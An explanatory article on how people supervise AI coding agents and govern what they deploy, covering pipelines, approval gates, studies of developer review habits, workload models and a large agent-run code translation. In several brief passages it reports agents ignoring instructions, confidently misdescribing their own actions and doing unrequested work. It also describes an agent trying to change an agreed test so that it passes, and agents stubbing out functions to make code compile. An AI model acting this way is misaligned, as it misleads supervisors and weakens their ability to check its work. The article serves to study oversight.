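# Human oversight of autonomous software agents: supervising their work and governing what they deploy

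## How software reaches users, and where agents now act

Human oversight of software agents is the work of directing, checking and, when necessary, stopping AI systems that write software, release it and run the machines it depends on. Companies automated much of this software work long ago with scripts that do the same thing every time and stop when a decision requires judgement. An AI model can now make the decision at several of those points. The easiest way to see which ones is to follow a change to a piece of software from the first request until users have it.

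### One change, from request to production

Suppose a hotel company has a booking form on its website, and the reception staff want guests to give an expected arrival time. Somebody writes a request to add a field to the form, store the answer, and show it at the front desk.

A developer makes a working copy of the code and adds the box on the page, a place in the database for the answer, and a line on the receptionist's screen. The main code, from which the company builds the site that guests use, is unchanged. The developer then opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of code changes submitted for checking before it joins the main code. The pull request shows line by line what the change adds and removes. A colleague reads it, perhaps asks what happens when a guest leaves the box empty, and approves it or sends it back.

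Opening the pull request also starts the *deployment pipeline*, the automated steps that build, test and release a software change. The build step turns the code into a program that can run. The tests then check that a booking goes through with or without an arrival time, and that the price calculation, which the change was not meant to affect, still gives the old total. If any of this fails, the pipeline stops and the developer has a failed build to repair. The cause may be the change itself or a "flaky" test, which passes on one run and fails on the next although the code is the same. Engineers call the build and test steps continuous integration and the release step continuous deployment, or CI/CD for short.

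Once the tests pass and the colleague approves, the developer merges the change into the main code, and the pipeline installs the new version in *staging*, a trial copy of the system where staff can make pretend bookings. *Production* is the live system that guests depend on. An *approval gate* usually separates the two, holding the release until a named person or an automated check approves it. A release manager might check the staging results and avoid releasing a new booking form on the Friday before a holiday. A cautious company then starts with a *canary release*, in which a small share of visitors gets the new form while staff watch for harm. If bookings start to fail, a *rollback* returns the system to its previous version.

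Running the form also takes work. Someone has to notice when it slows down, find the cause and restart whatever has hung. Someone has to rent extra machines before the summer rush and give them back afterwards.

### From code completion to agents

The first AI tools for software development helped only with writing code. Code completion predicts the next few words or lines and displays them as a suggestion, which the developer accepts or ignores. Such a tool runs nothing, so it cannot test whether its suggestions work.

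A *software agent* is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can plan, act on files and systems, see the result and continue. Given the arrival-time request, a completion tool would finish the line the developer had begun. An agent would search the code for the booking form and edit the page, the database and the reception screen. It would then run the tests, learn from the error message that the database rejects an empty arrival time, fix that, rerun the tests and open the pull request. The agent's *supervisor* is the person who directs it, checks its work and can stop it, and who may have contributed only one sentence up to this point.

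For oversight, the loop matters more than the quality of the code. A person can reject a wrong suggestion before it takes effect, but by the time they read about a wrong action, it has already happened and the agent may have taken ten further steps that depend on it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the AI company uses its own Claude models, suggests when the shift came. The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as the models worked alone for longer. Agents at the company now delegate hours of work to other agents.

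### Where agents act on the path

Agents now work at every stage that the booking form passed through, though with very different degrees of freedom.

Writing code is the most familiar work that agents do. According to Anthropic, the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, has more than doubled since late 2025. Agents also review code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. People disagree about how far such a reviewer can replace a human one.

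*From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) traces the automated repair of failed builds back to Repairnator, a research system that watched for failed builds, generated a candidate fix and submitted it as a pull request. The paper also describes products from Nx, Datadog and Gitar that work in much the same way. Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment*, a lesson for companies that adopt its coding agent, starts with a more limited agent that changes nothing. This agent reads the log of the failed build, names the most likely cause, judges whether the failure is flaky or real, and writes a three-line note for the people on the pull request.

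The same lesson then takes the agent into releasing, with an insurer's customer portal as its example. The agent has one tool to release a version, one to report on the system's health and one to roll back. What it may do with them depends on where it is:

- In development, where engineers try things out, the agent releases without asking anybody.
- In staging, it releases the version that people have already approved for the main code and waits five minutes. It then reads the share of requests that ended in a server error and rolls back if that share exceeds 1% for any part of the portal.
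- In production, it prepares the release, and a named release manager authorises it. The agent may still roll back by itself, because the insurer approved that procedure in advance.

Under this design, an agent could take the arrival-time field as far as the production gate but would have to stop there. The lesson, though, is a vendor's recommendation and gives no evidence of how many companies follow it.

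Other vendors offer agents that check changes before release. In June, Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), announced a preview in which its DevOps Agent reviews code changes for release readiness and runs its own release tests.

Agents respond to faults after software is released. Microsoft sells one such agent for its Azure cloud, the Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping live systems working). In review mode, as Microsoft describes it, the agent reports that a service is running slowly and proposes a restart, which an administrator approves or denies. In autonomous mode, the agent restarts the service and tells people afterwards.

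An agent can respond to a faulty release much faster than a person can. In a scripted demonstration by Microsoft, the presenter deploys a deliberately slow version of a shop's software, and response times rise from about 50 milliseconds to about 1,500. An alert fires four and a half minutes later. The agent restores the old version about four seconds after the alert, by which time a human engineer would barely have read it. But the demonstration contains one fault with one known fix, so it provides little evidence of how the agent would choose between several plausible fixes.

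The same product can also add and remove machines. Microsoft says the agent may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and giving it more computing capacity in another, and that it can take any action Azure's command-line tool offers. That tool can create and delete machines. Unless permission rules prevent it, the agent's fix for a slow booking form can therefore also change the monthly bill.

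### Working within the rules and changing them

A list of the stages where agents act does not alone show how much power an organisation has given them. An agent that edits one line of a release policy may have more power than one that repairs a hundred builds a day. Barnes and colleagues offer a distinction that helps to assess this power.

*Data-plane authority* is power to act within one run of a pipeline. An agent uses this authority when it writes a fix for the booking form's failed build or reruns a flaky test. *Control-plane authority* is power to change the pipeline's rules, such as its approval gates and release policies. An agent would use this authority if it removed the requirement that a release manager approve production releases, or raised from 1% to 5% the error rate that triggers a rollback.

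Weakening a gate has a much larger *blast radius* (how many systems, users or teams an action can harm if it is wrong) than a bad fix. A bad fix damages one change, and later steps of the pipeline may still catch it. A weakened gate lets through faults in every later change, from every team that uses the pipeline, and no test fails on the day someone weakens it. Barnes and colleagues also worry about drift, in which an organisation first lets an agent write fixes, then edit the files that define the pipeline's steps, then adjust release thresholds. Each extension looks reasonable when someone proposes it, but by the end agents are in effect deciding what goes live.

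In their sample of research prototypes and commercial platforms, they found no system that let an agent change deployment policies, approval gates, rollback thresholds or the definition of the pipeline's steps without human approval. They also found that the systems' safety came almost entirely from the pull requests, permissions and gates around the agent. None of the agents had built-in safety constraints that would hold without those controls. If that is right, it would be odd to give an agent control-plane authority, which is power over the controls that make it safe to use.

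The finding, published in May 2026, deserves some caution. The paper refers at one point to all publicly documented systems, but its sample is a set of examples and, by its own account, not the result of a systematic review. It relies partly on vendors' documentation, with a warning that this may be incomplete or coloured by marketing. Systems that companies have built privately for their own use would not appear in it.

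Requiring human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Many organisations keep the pipeline's rules in text files next to the code, so an agent can propose a new field and a weaker test requirement in the same pull request. A reviewer who skims the request can approve both changes without noticing the weaker requirement.

Two products outside the paper's sample come closer to letting an agent change the release rules. The Azure agent in autonomous mode has wide power over live systems, which could in principle extend to a pipeline's settings, but the uses Microsoft describes, restarts and changes of capacity, do not change those rules. The AWS agent advises on individual releases. AWS's *What's new* for September 2026 lists the recommendations its release report can give, from "BLOCK" through "Deploy with Caution" to "Standard Deployment", but giving this advice does not alter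 the gate. Neither product is a clear counterexample, but two products are far too few to establish that no vendor has let an agent change the release rules since May.

### How much of the code AI now writes

The first stage of the path has changed quickly, according to the companies' own figures. In October 2024, Google's chief executive told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted (Pichai, 2024). By April 2026 the share was 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn (Pichai, 2026). Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

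All of these figures are self-reported, and the two companies' figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic counts lines that reached production and that it can attribute to Claude. It considers this count conservative because its attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code, so even within one company the result varies by about ten percentage points depending on what is counted.

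Pichai did not define the 75%. Google Research's earlier *AI in software engineering at Google* used a measure that covered only code completion. It divided the number of characters developers accepted from AI suggestions by the total they accepted or typed by hand. A developer who typed 60 characters and accepted 40 would score 40%, and pasted text would not count. It is unknown whether the 75% was calculated in a similar way.

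Elsewhere AI wrote a smaller share of code, at least until recently, though the figures are old for this field. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft's chief executive had put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025, and that a study in *Science* found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions (short units of code in a common programming language) from the United States on GitHub.

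The share of code written by AI leaves out most of what an overseer would want to know. It does not distinguish an accepted suggestion from a day of unattended agent work, and "approved by engineers" can mean a careful reading or a glance. The total volume of code is also growing. Anthropic cites about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, and it names human code review as a new bottleneck in its own work.

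So the hotel company can no longer assume that a person wrote the arrival-time field, or that a person will be the first to act when it breaks. It has to decide what an agent's supervisor does all day, how much agent work one supervisor can follow, and what safeguards must be in place before an agent may release software or spend money on machines. It also has to know who is responsible for the result, which becomes harder once agents act under their own identities and across departments. The Azure agent already does both. According to Microsoft's *azure sre agent* page, it now has its own identity in the company's login system and works with other teams' agents.

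## What a person supervising coding agents does

Most of a supervisor's work happens before the agent starts and after it stops. The most detailed description so far is *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom used agents every day, in July and August 2025. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing what it produced.

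Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, which also employs the researchers. Interviewees were asked what they did before, during and after a run, so the division into four parts partly reflects the interviewers' questions. The study is useful for learning what supervisors can do, but it is weak evidence of how often supervisors in general do it.

### Setting limits and agreeing a plan

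Before delegating, a supervisor can choose which actions the agent may take without asking, forbid certain code libraries, and list things it must never delete. Some developers also keep a file of standing instructions for the agent next to the code, describing how the project is organised. One interviewee considered this file the most important part of the setup and revised it constantly.

Such limits prevent only the failures that somebody has already seen or can imagine. An agent may also ignore a written instruction, which several interviewees had seen happen. A supervisor who needs the agent never to delete the hotel's bookings should take away its ability to delete them. Not everyone set limits. One developer had never changed the default settings, and another worked with an agent that a different team had set up and did not know who had chosen its model.

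Planning with the agent also prevents conflicting decisions. An agent fills every gap in its instructions with its own decision, and may later forget that decision and make a different one. In the booking-form example, it might save arrival times in the hotel's local time in one place and in the guest's local time in another. Each piece would work by itself, but the times would be inconsistent. A plan settles such questions before the agent writes any code. Supervisors also divide the work into pieces small enough to test separately, and sometimes write the few most important lines themselves.

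It is hard to know how much to explain to an agent. One interviewee said that if a plan describes a trip from one town to another with a stop on the way, the agent will code exactly that, when the software should also let the user set how long the stop lasts. Developers could not tell in advance which details an agent would miss, and at some point explaining the task takes longer than doing it.

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, found a similar reliance on planning. ("Vibe coding" means trusting an agent's output without reading it carefully.) The researchers watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. Two of the 13 had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time. The median developer averaged 1.8 steps per request.

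The survey suggests why they kept control of the planning. Twenty-eight respondents described agents as suitable for following a well-defined plan and only two as unsuitable. But 13 favoured having agents draw up the high-level plan, and 23 were against it.

### Watching the agent run

A supervisor can follow an agent live by reading its log of actions or its written reasoning, and can pause or stop it. This should catch an agent that is repeating itself or has departed from the plan. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely followed agents live, and most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Correcting an agent mid-run often failed. One developer had given up on it and would instead stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

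The researchers suggest that people seldom watched because they delegated small tasks. If an agent finishes in a minute or two, it is easier to wait and read the result. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The median turn, from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns were getting longer. Between October 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat.

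Leaving agents unwatched probably does not suit the hours-long tasks that agents at Anthropic now hand to one another. If an agent misreads the request five minutes in, the supervisor may have to read two hours' worth of code and perhaps throw it away. Supervisors also cannot treat a long run as a warning sign when every run is long. One interviewee found that after 30 minutes to an hour, agents began doing things he had not asked for. His remark is an anecdote from 2025, not a measured limit, and newer models may stay on task longer.

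Anthropic's data also suggest that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Claude Code normally asks permission for each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or correct a mistake (32% of interruptions), and the second was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

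Anthropic concludes that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible but generous, since experienced users still did not interrupt about 91% of turns. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote in a heading on the same data that they "don't intervene much more often". The figures do not show whether people interrupted at the right moments or how many harmful actions they missed. People who reach 750 sessions may also be the ones who trusted the tool from the start.

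Claude Code also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. A supervisor should welcome these questions but not depend on them, because an agent that is confidently wrong is unlikely to ask. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees estimated that an agent explained its own actions wrongly about 10% of the time, and said it sounded just as confident in those cases.

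### Reviewing the result, and four shortcuts

The interviewees talked about review more than any other part of their work. They compared the old and new code, ran the tests, tried the software, and sometimes asked a second AI model to judge the result. This catches unfinished code and references to things that do not exist. One developer approved every line because colleagues would expect an explanation in meetings of how the code worked. Others were happy to check very little when the code was for a throwaway prototype.

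Reading someone else's code is slow. One developer who wanted only to change a font size spent quite a while finding out how the agent had built the page. Each correction also restarts the review, since the agent may have changed other parts while fixing the fault. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts people used to cope. The hotel's booking form shows how each can mislead.

Some developers checked the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Suppose the plan for the arrival-time field leaves the price calculation alone, but while working, the agent finds that the form and the price calculation share a piece of code, and edits it. A developer who checks only the plan would not see that change.

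Others treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct, but tests can miss bugs. If a guest in New York types 15:00, a hotel's site might convert the time and show 21:00 to the reception desk in Paris. Tests run only on a machine set to Paris time would all pass despite this bug. One interviewee thought people could stop reading code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests and the specification captured everything the product's designers wanted, which is hard to achieve.

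A third habit was skimming. One developer glanced at the names of the functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) and then at the agent's summary of its changes. This can reveal a function that should not be there, but it does not reveal a bad edit inside a legitimate function. For example, while tidying the function that checks a guest's dates, the agent could drop the rule that departure must come after arrival.

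Finally, people deferred to the agent on subjects they knew little about. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line, and the code looked legitimate to him. Someone with a month's knowledge may notice nonsense, but could easily accept an outdated way of protecting guests' personal data. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but two models that have learned the same outdated advice will also agree.

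The researchers think the amount of work makes these shortcuts necessary, and they are probably right that nobody can read everything. But the agent wrote at least part of the plan, the summary and often the tests, so a supervisor who relies only on these is checking the agent's account against itself. Some of the evidence should come from elsewhere, even if only from one test written by a colleague and five minutes of using the form.

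The developers in the study by Huang and colleagues appear more careful than the interviewees. Nine of the 13 reviewed every change, and all nine were working in areas they knew. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code but monitored the agent's decisions and the program's behavior. The method may explain part of the difference, because people have good reason to read carefully while a researcher watches, whereas the interviewees were describing ordinary weeks.

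None of the survey respondents thought agents were suited to working entirely by themselves. Of the eleven who mentioned the systems that test and release software, eight thought agents were unsuitable for that work. These opinions date from autumn 2025 and may have changed since.

### What supervising does to skill and to the job

The worry that overseers will lose the skills they need long predates coding agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about people who monitor automated industrial plants. They have to step in when the automation fails, but it has taken over the routine work that would have given them the practice to do so. The first overseers manage because they once did the job by hand, but their successors will never have done it. Bainbridge also doubted that people could stay attentive while watching for something that hardly ever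 happens.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand code that an agent has just written for them. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a tic-tac-toe variant on a five-by-five board. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The rest had a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code without being able to look at it.

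| Question about the student's own code | Correct with agent | Correct with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent pieces is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| What is this piece for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the question about two equivalent pieces, so the agent group barely recognised their own programs. However, the groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, an ability a supervisor arguably needs more than a memory of the exact wording. The researchers suspect that the prediction questions were too easy, but they also acknowledge that people who work with agents may learn how a website behaves without learning its code.

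All the students then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot's help, and the two groups did about equally well. According to the researchers' analysis, the agent group began with better code but understood it less, and the two effects cancelled out.

Closer review was associated with better understanding. Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, against 62% for those who let edits through automatically. But these groups had only seven and six members, and the careful reviewers also knew more to begin with. The careful reviewers still averaged lower than the chatbot group.

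Students who knew little about web development used the agent to build games as accurate as those of students who knew a lot, but they understood the games less well. A manager therefore cannot judge from working software whether the person who supervised it understands it. Asking that person may help, since students' ratings of their own understanding loosely tracked their test scores. The experiment used one small task and GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. It covered only a single session, so it does not show whether skill declines over years, as Bainbridge expected.

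Some developers share her concern about successors. For *The AI-Native Developer* (2026), Choudhuri, Kalliamvakou and colleagues surveyed more than 1,300 developers and interviewed 22 who were fluent with AI. Some interviewees wondered whether they were becoming better engineers or only better at writing prompts. Several asked what beginners would fail to learn if they delegated to AI from their first day.

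The survey also covered which work developers want to keep. According to co-author Brian Houck's newsletter summary of the study, they rated coding, debugging, design and testing as valuable and central to their professional identity, but were open to more AI help with all of it. They were far more protective of dealing with customers and explaining the work to the people who depend on it, where AI could help them prepare but they wanted the final say.

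The evidence on job satisfaction is mixed. Many developers told Choudhuri and colleagues that their work had become less meaningful, but respondents to a survey by Huang and colleagues rated their enjoyment of working with agents, compared with working without them, at 5.1 out of 6 on average. That survey recruited people active in AI projects on GitHub, so it probably overstates how much developers in general enjoy the change. Enjoyment may also depend on how many agents a person runs. In NYU's *Google Developers Find That with AI, Judgment Is More Important Than JavaScript*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius says that managing several agents can leave people with less control over their own time.

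### Supervising without a coding background

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers the most direct evidence that non-programmers can direct agents. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. Managers did slightly better than the software workers. A session counted as a success only if a model judged that the person had achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as passed tests or saved work.

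Knowledge of the task made more difference than occupation. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and who notices when it mishandles the end of the month. Sessions succeeded 15% of the time when the person appeared to be a novice at the task, compared with 28% to 33% at the intermediate level and above, so most of the benefit came from having a working knowledge of the subject. When something went wrong, novices gave up in 19% of cases and everyone else in 5% to 7%.

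Several limitations weaken this finding a little. A model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was whether the person corrected the agent or the agent corrected the person, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. The study also compares different people rather than following the same people as they learn. More importantly for oversight, it measures whether people got what they wanted, not whether they would have caught a dangerous fault. It counts passed tests as evidence of success, but relying on them is one of the shortcuts that can mislead a reviewer.

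Other findings suggest that technical knowledge does matter. Students who knew more about web development understood the agent's code better, and 65 of the 99 developers surveyed by Huang and colleagues said that their existing expertise was critical to using agents well. The studies can be reconciled if supervision consists of separate tasks, only some of which require coding knowledge. A person without a coding background can learn to state the requirement, question the plan, choose the cases to test and stop the agent. They cannot judge the code itself, so someone or something else has to.

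### A worked delegation

Suppose the hotel's reservations manager supervises the agent that adds the arrival-time field, and a developer will read the code before it merges. She has never programmed. Her instruction might be:

> Add an optional field for the expected arrival time to the booking form. Save the answer with the booking and show it on the reception screen. Use the hotel's local time. Do not change how prices are calculated. Write a plan first, and do not edit any files until I agree to it.

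The developer limits what the agent can do. The agent works on a separate copy of the code with made-up guest data, and has no password or key for staging or production. It cannot edit the price calculation or the agreed tests, and it must ask before adding any outside library.

The agent proposes to change the database, then the form, then the reception screen, and then the confirmation email. The manager removes the email change, which nobody asked for. She also notices that the plan ignores guests who arrive after midnight. A guest with a two-night booking from 12 June who arrives at 00:30 on the 13th still owes for the night of the 12th. She adds this case to the plan and tells the agent to do only the first step and then wait.

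They also agree on what evidence the manager will see. Tests will cover a booking with an arrival time, a booking without one, a booking from a guest in another time zone, and a booking from a guest who arrives after midnight. The developer will write the midnight test so that at least one check does not come from the agent. After each step, the manager wants the test results themselves and a list of every changed file, in addition to the agent's summary. She will also make a few bookings herself on the trial copy.

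She decides in advance to stop the agent if it changes a file outside the plan, hits the same error three times, asks for access to live bookings, tries to alter an agreed test, or spends more than 20 minutes on a step. The numbers are a matter of judgement, but choosing them beforehand means she doesn't have to decide during a run whether to let the agent continue.

The first two steps go well, and she saves a version after each. In the third, the agent moves the start of late guests' bookings to the 13th so that they appear on the correct day's list at reception. The midnight test fails because the guest now pays for one night instead of two. The agent reports that the expected price is out of date and asks permission to change it in the test.

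She stops the agent here. She can tell without reading the code that the guest owes for two nights. She returns to the version saved after the second step, losing one step of work, and starts a new session with an added instruction that an arrival time must never change the dates of a booking. When all the tests pass and her own bookings look right, she hands the change to the developer, who can check things she cannot, such as whether the new field lets an attacker into the guest database.

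## How much agent work one person can supervise

The reservations manager supervised one agent and spent much of that time waiting for it. She could have directed a second agent, and perhaps a third, while the first was working. Research on people who control several robots offers a rough way to estimate how many agents she could manage.

### The fan-out estimate

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term *fan-out* for the number of robots one person can control at once. It depends on two lengths of time. Unattended time is how long a robot goes on doing useful work after the person turns away. Attention time is how long the person must then spend on it before it can continue. The same estimate works for software agents:

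> number of agents ≤ (unattended time + attention time) / attention time

Suppose each agent works for 25 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the manager's attention for an answer or a new instruction. Each round takes 30 minutes, so she can run at most six agents. If she also spends 15 minutes checking what each agent produced, each one needs 20 minutes of her attention in a 45-minute round. The limit drops to 2.25, so she can run two agents.

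Longer runs help less than expected because they leave more work to check. If an agent ran for 50 minutes and its work took 30 minutes to review, the limit would be 2.4 agents. If review time grows in proportion to run length, she could not supervise three agents, however long the runs. Very short runs also keep the limit low. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, and if each turn needs even one minute of attention, the limit is below two.

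The formula leaves out the time needed to switch between tasks. If the manager needs 3 minutes to remember what an agent was doing and why, the limit falls from six to four. The formula also assumes that agents need help one at a time. Six agents at 5 minutes each fill her whole half hour, so when two need help at once, one has to wait, and she has no spare time later to catch up. The estimate is therefore a maximum, and a sensible number of agents is lower.

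An agent does no further work while it waits for an answer, so it doesn't add to its supervisor's backlog. But it can start a new change as soon as it finishes one, and the finished changes accumulate for whoever has to review them.

### How a review queue grows

The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, changes that arrive at random moments, and review times that vary randomly around an average. If the reviewer can keep up at all, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

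> 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where both are numbers of changes per day. With capacity for 10 changes a day and 8 arrivals, a change takes half a day on average. With 9.5 arrivals it takes two days. An increase of less than 20% in the work has quadrupled the delay, and the average number of unfinished changes has gone from 4 to 19. This happens because a reviewer cannot store up the idle hours of a quiet morning and use them on a busy afternoon.

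With 16 arrivals a day, the formula no longer applies, because the queue grows by 6 changes a day. After four working weeks, 120 changes are waiting, and a new one has to wait 12 working days.

Real queues rarely get that far, because people review faster when work piles up. A reviewer with 120 changes waiting can double her capacity by spending half as long on each, and the queue will then look manageable. Capacity is fixed in the model, but in practice it depends on how carefully people read.

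### What happened when one company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of such an increase at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of who used AI tools and when.

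Output per active developer rose from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised output about 1.5-fold, but they consider the exact size of the gain uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

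Careful review did not double along with reviewers' load. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests on which any human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so these figures do not measure attention directly. But with twice the load, reviewers probably did not read everything as closely as before.

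The delays fit the queueing model at first. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth originally took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours, then fell to about 73 in 2026. According to He and colleagues, this queue never returned to its earlier speed. Delays across all pull requests fell in early 2026, but only because more changes bypassed careful review, and people did not review any faster. The monthly figures are noisy, and the changes that people still commented on in 2026 may have been the harder ones.

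It is less clear whether the thinner review did any harm. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers did not do disproportionately more bug fixing after merging AI-written code. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, the researchers had no records of outages or of faults that nobody had reversed. They also estimate that reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold with AI use, because the total number of changes grew, and users are affected by the number of faults, whatever their share of changes.

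The company was also an unusually favourable place to try this. It put no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools, and many of its code repositories were new. The gain from AI was small and statistically uncertain in repositories created before 2022, so a company with mostly old code might see a smaller increase in output and a less severe review problem.

### How much of the extra code reaches users

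One company's merged pull requests don't measure whether users get more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public activity and Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. They matched each person who adopted a tool with someone who never did but had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. Going back a year reduced the risk of comparing adopters with people who were also quietly using AI.

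The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A release here is a packaged version of the software that others can install.

| What the researchers counted | Code completion | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
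| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The researchers found that code completion, these agents, and agents that work independently and return a finished pull request together increased commits by 180% and releases by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a weak-link model, in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means more code is a poor replacement for the effort of reviewing and integrating it. Suppose human effort stays fixed at a stage where 1% more incoming code would raise output by 0.5%. In the model, doubling the code then raises that stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

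Another possible explanation for at least part of the gap is that agents write wordier code, which would add lines without adding function. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines while the number of files per pull request hardly changed, which is consistent with wordier code. But wordier code does not easily explain why commits rose by 109% and releases by 20%.

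Releases are also an awkward measure because they vary in size. A developer who publishes one version a month could put twice as many improvements into each without changing the number of releases. The release figures cover only the minority of developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, and they range by tool from 29% for Claude Code to almost nothing for OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own agent. The effect was also still growing gradually, as one would expect if releasing software takes longer than writing it.

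Even if human effort is the limit, the scarce part may be deciding what to build or finding people who want it, rather than review. The researchers looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. The study supports the idea that writing code is no longer the main constraint, but it doesn't show that supervision is.

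### One engineer and 64 agents

The best counterexample is the translation of Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised up to 64 agents at a time as they translated 535,496 lines of code over 11 days in May 2026. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model, so he has an interest in presenting the project favorably.

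Sumner ran up to 64 agents at once by supervising workflows, which are scripted loops that hand tasks to agents, rather than each agent individually. Individual supervision looks impossible at a fan-out of 64 by the formula, because an agent that needed 5 minutes of attention would have to work unattended for more than five hours. Typically one agent in a workflow wrote the code, two others tried to find faults in it, and another applied the corrections. He used about 50 workflows in all and ran four at once at the peak, each with 16 agents. When he saw a bad result, he changed the workflow's instructions, so the correction applied to everything the workflow did afterwards.

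He had to step in often. About two minutes after he first started the agents on all 1,448 files, they began running version-control commands that disrupted one another's work. Later, when he asked for code that would compile (pass Rust's built-in checks and become a runnable program), agents replaced the troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He didn't have to read thousands of lines of code to deal with either problem, but he did have to be watching the agents.

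Nobody could have reviewed the result in the ordinary way. The final change added about a million lines, and reading one line per second without sleep would have taken longer than the whole project. Sumner read a good deal of it beside the original, and otherwise checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. (Whether agents can replace human reviewers is a separate question.) Several things made this defensible:

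- Bun already had a large test suite that did not depend on the language Bun was written in. On one platform it ran about 60,000 tests containing 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged only after the whole suite passed on every platform, and he confirmed that no tests had been skipped.
- The old program defined the right answer. An agent that was unsure what a function should do could look it up, and a reviewer could compare the two versions.
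- Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried the process on three files before he scaled it up.
- The work could wait. Merging the new code did not release it to users, so there was time to find faults.

The project also cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, before counting Sumner's time or the years of work that went into the tests.

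The tests missed some of the faults that the translation introduced. By July, the team knew of 19 and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a debugging check, which Rust removes from the version that users get, so only the developers' version worked. In another, an agent had left in a temporary number that reduced the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

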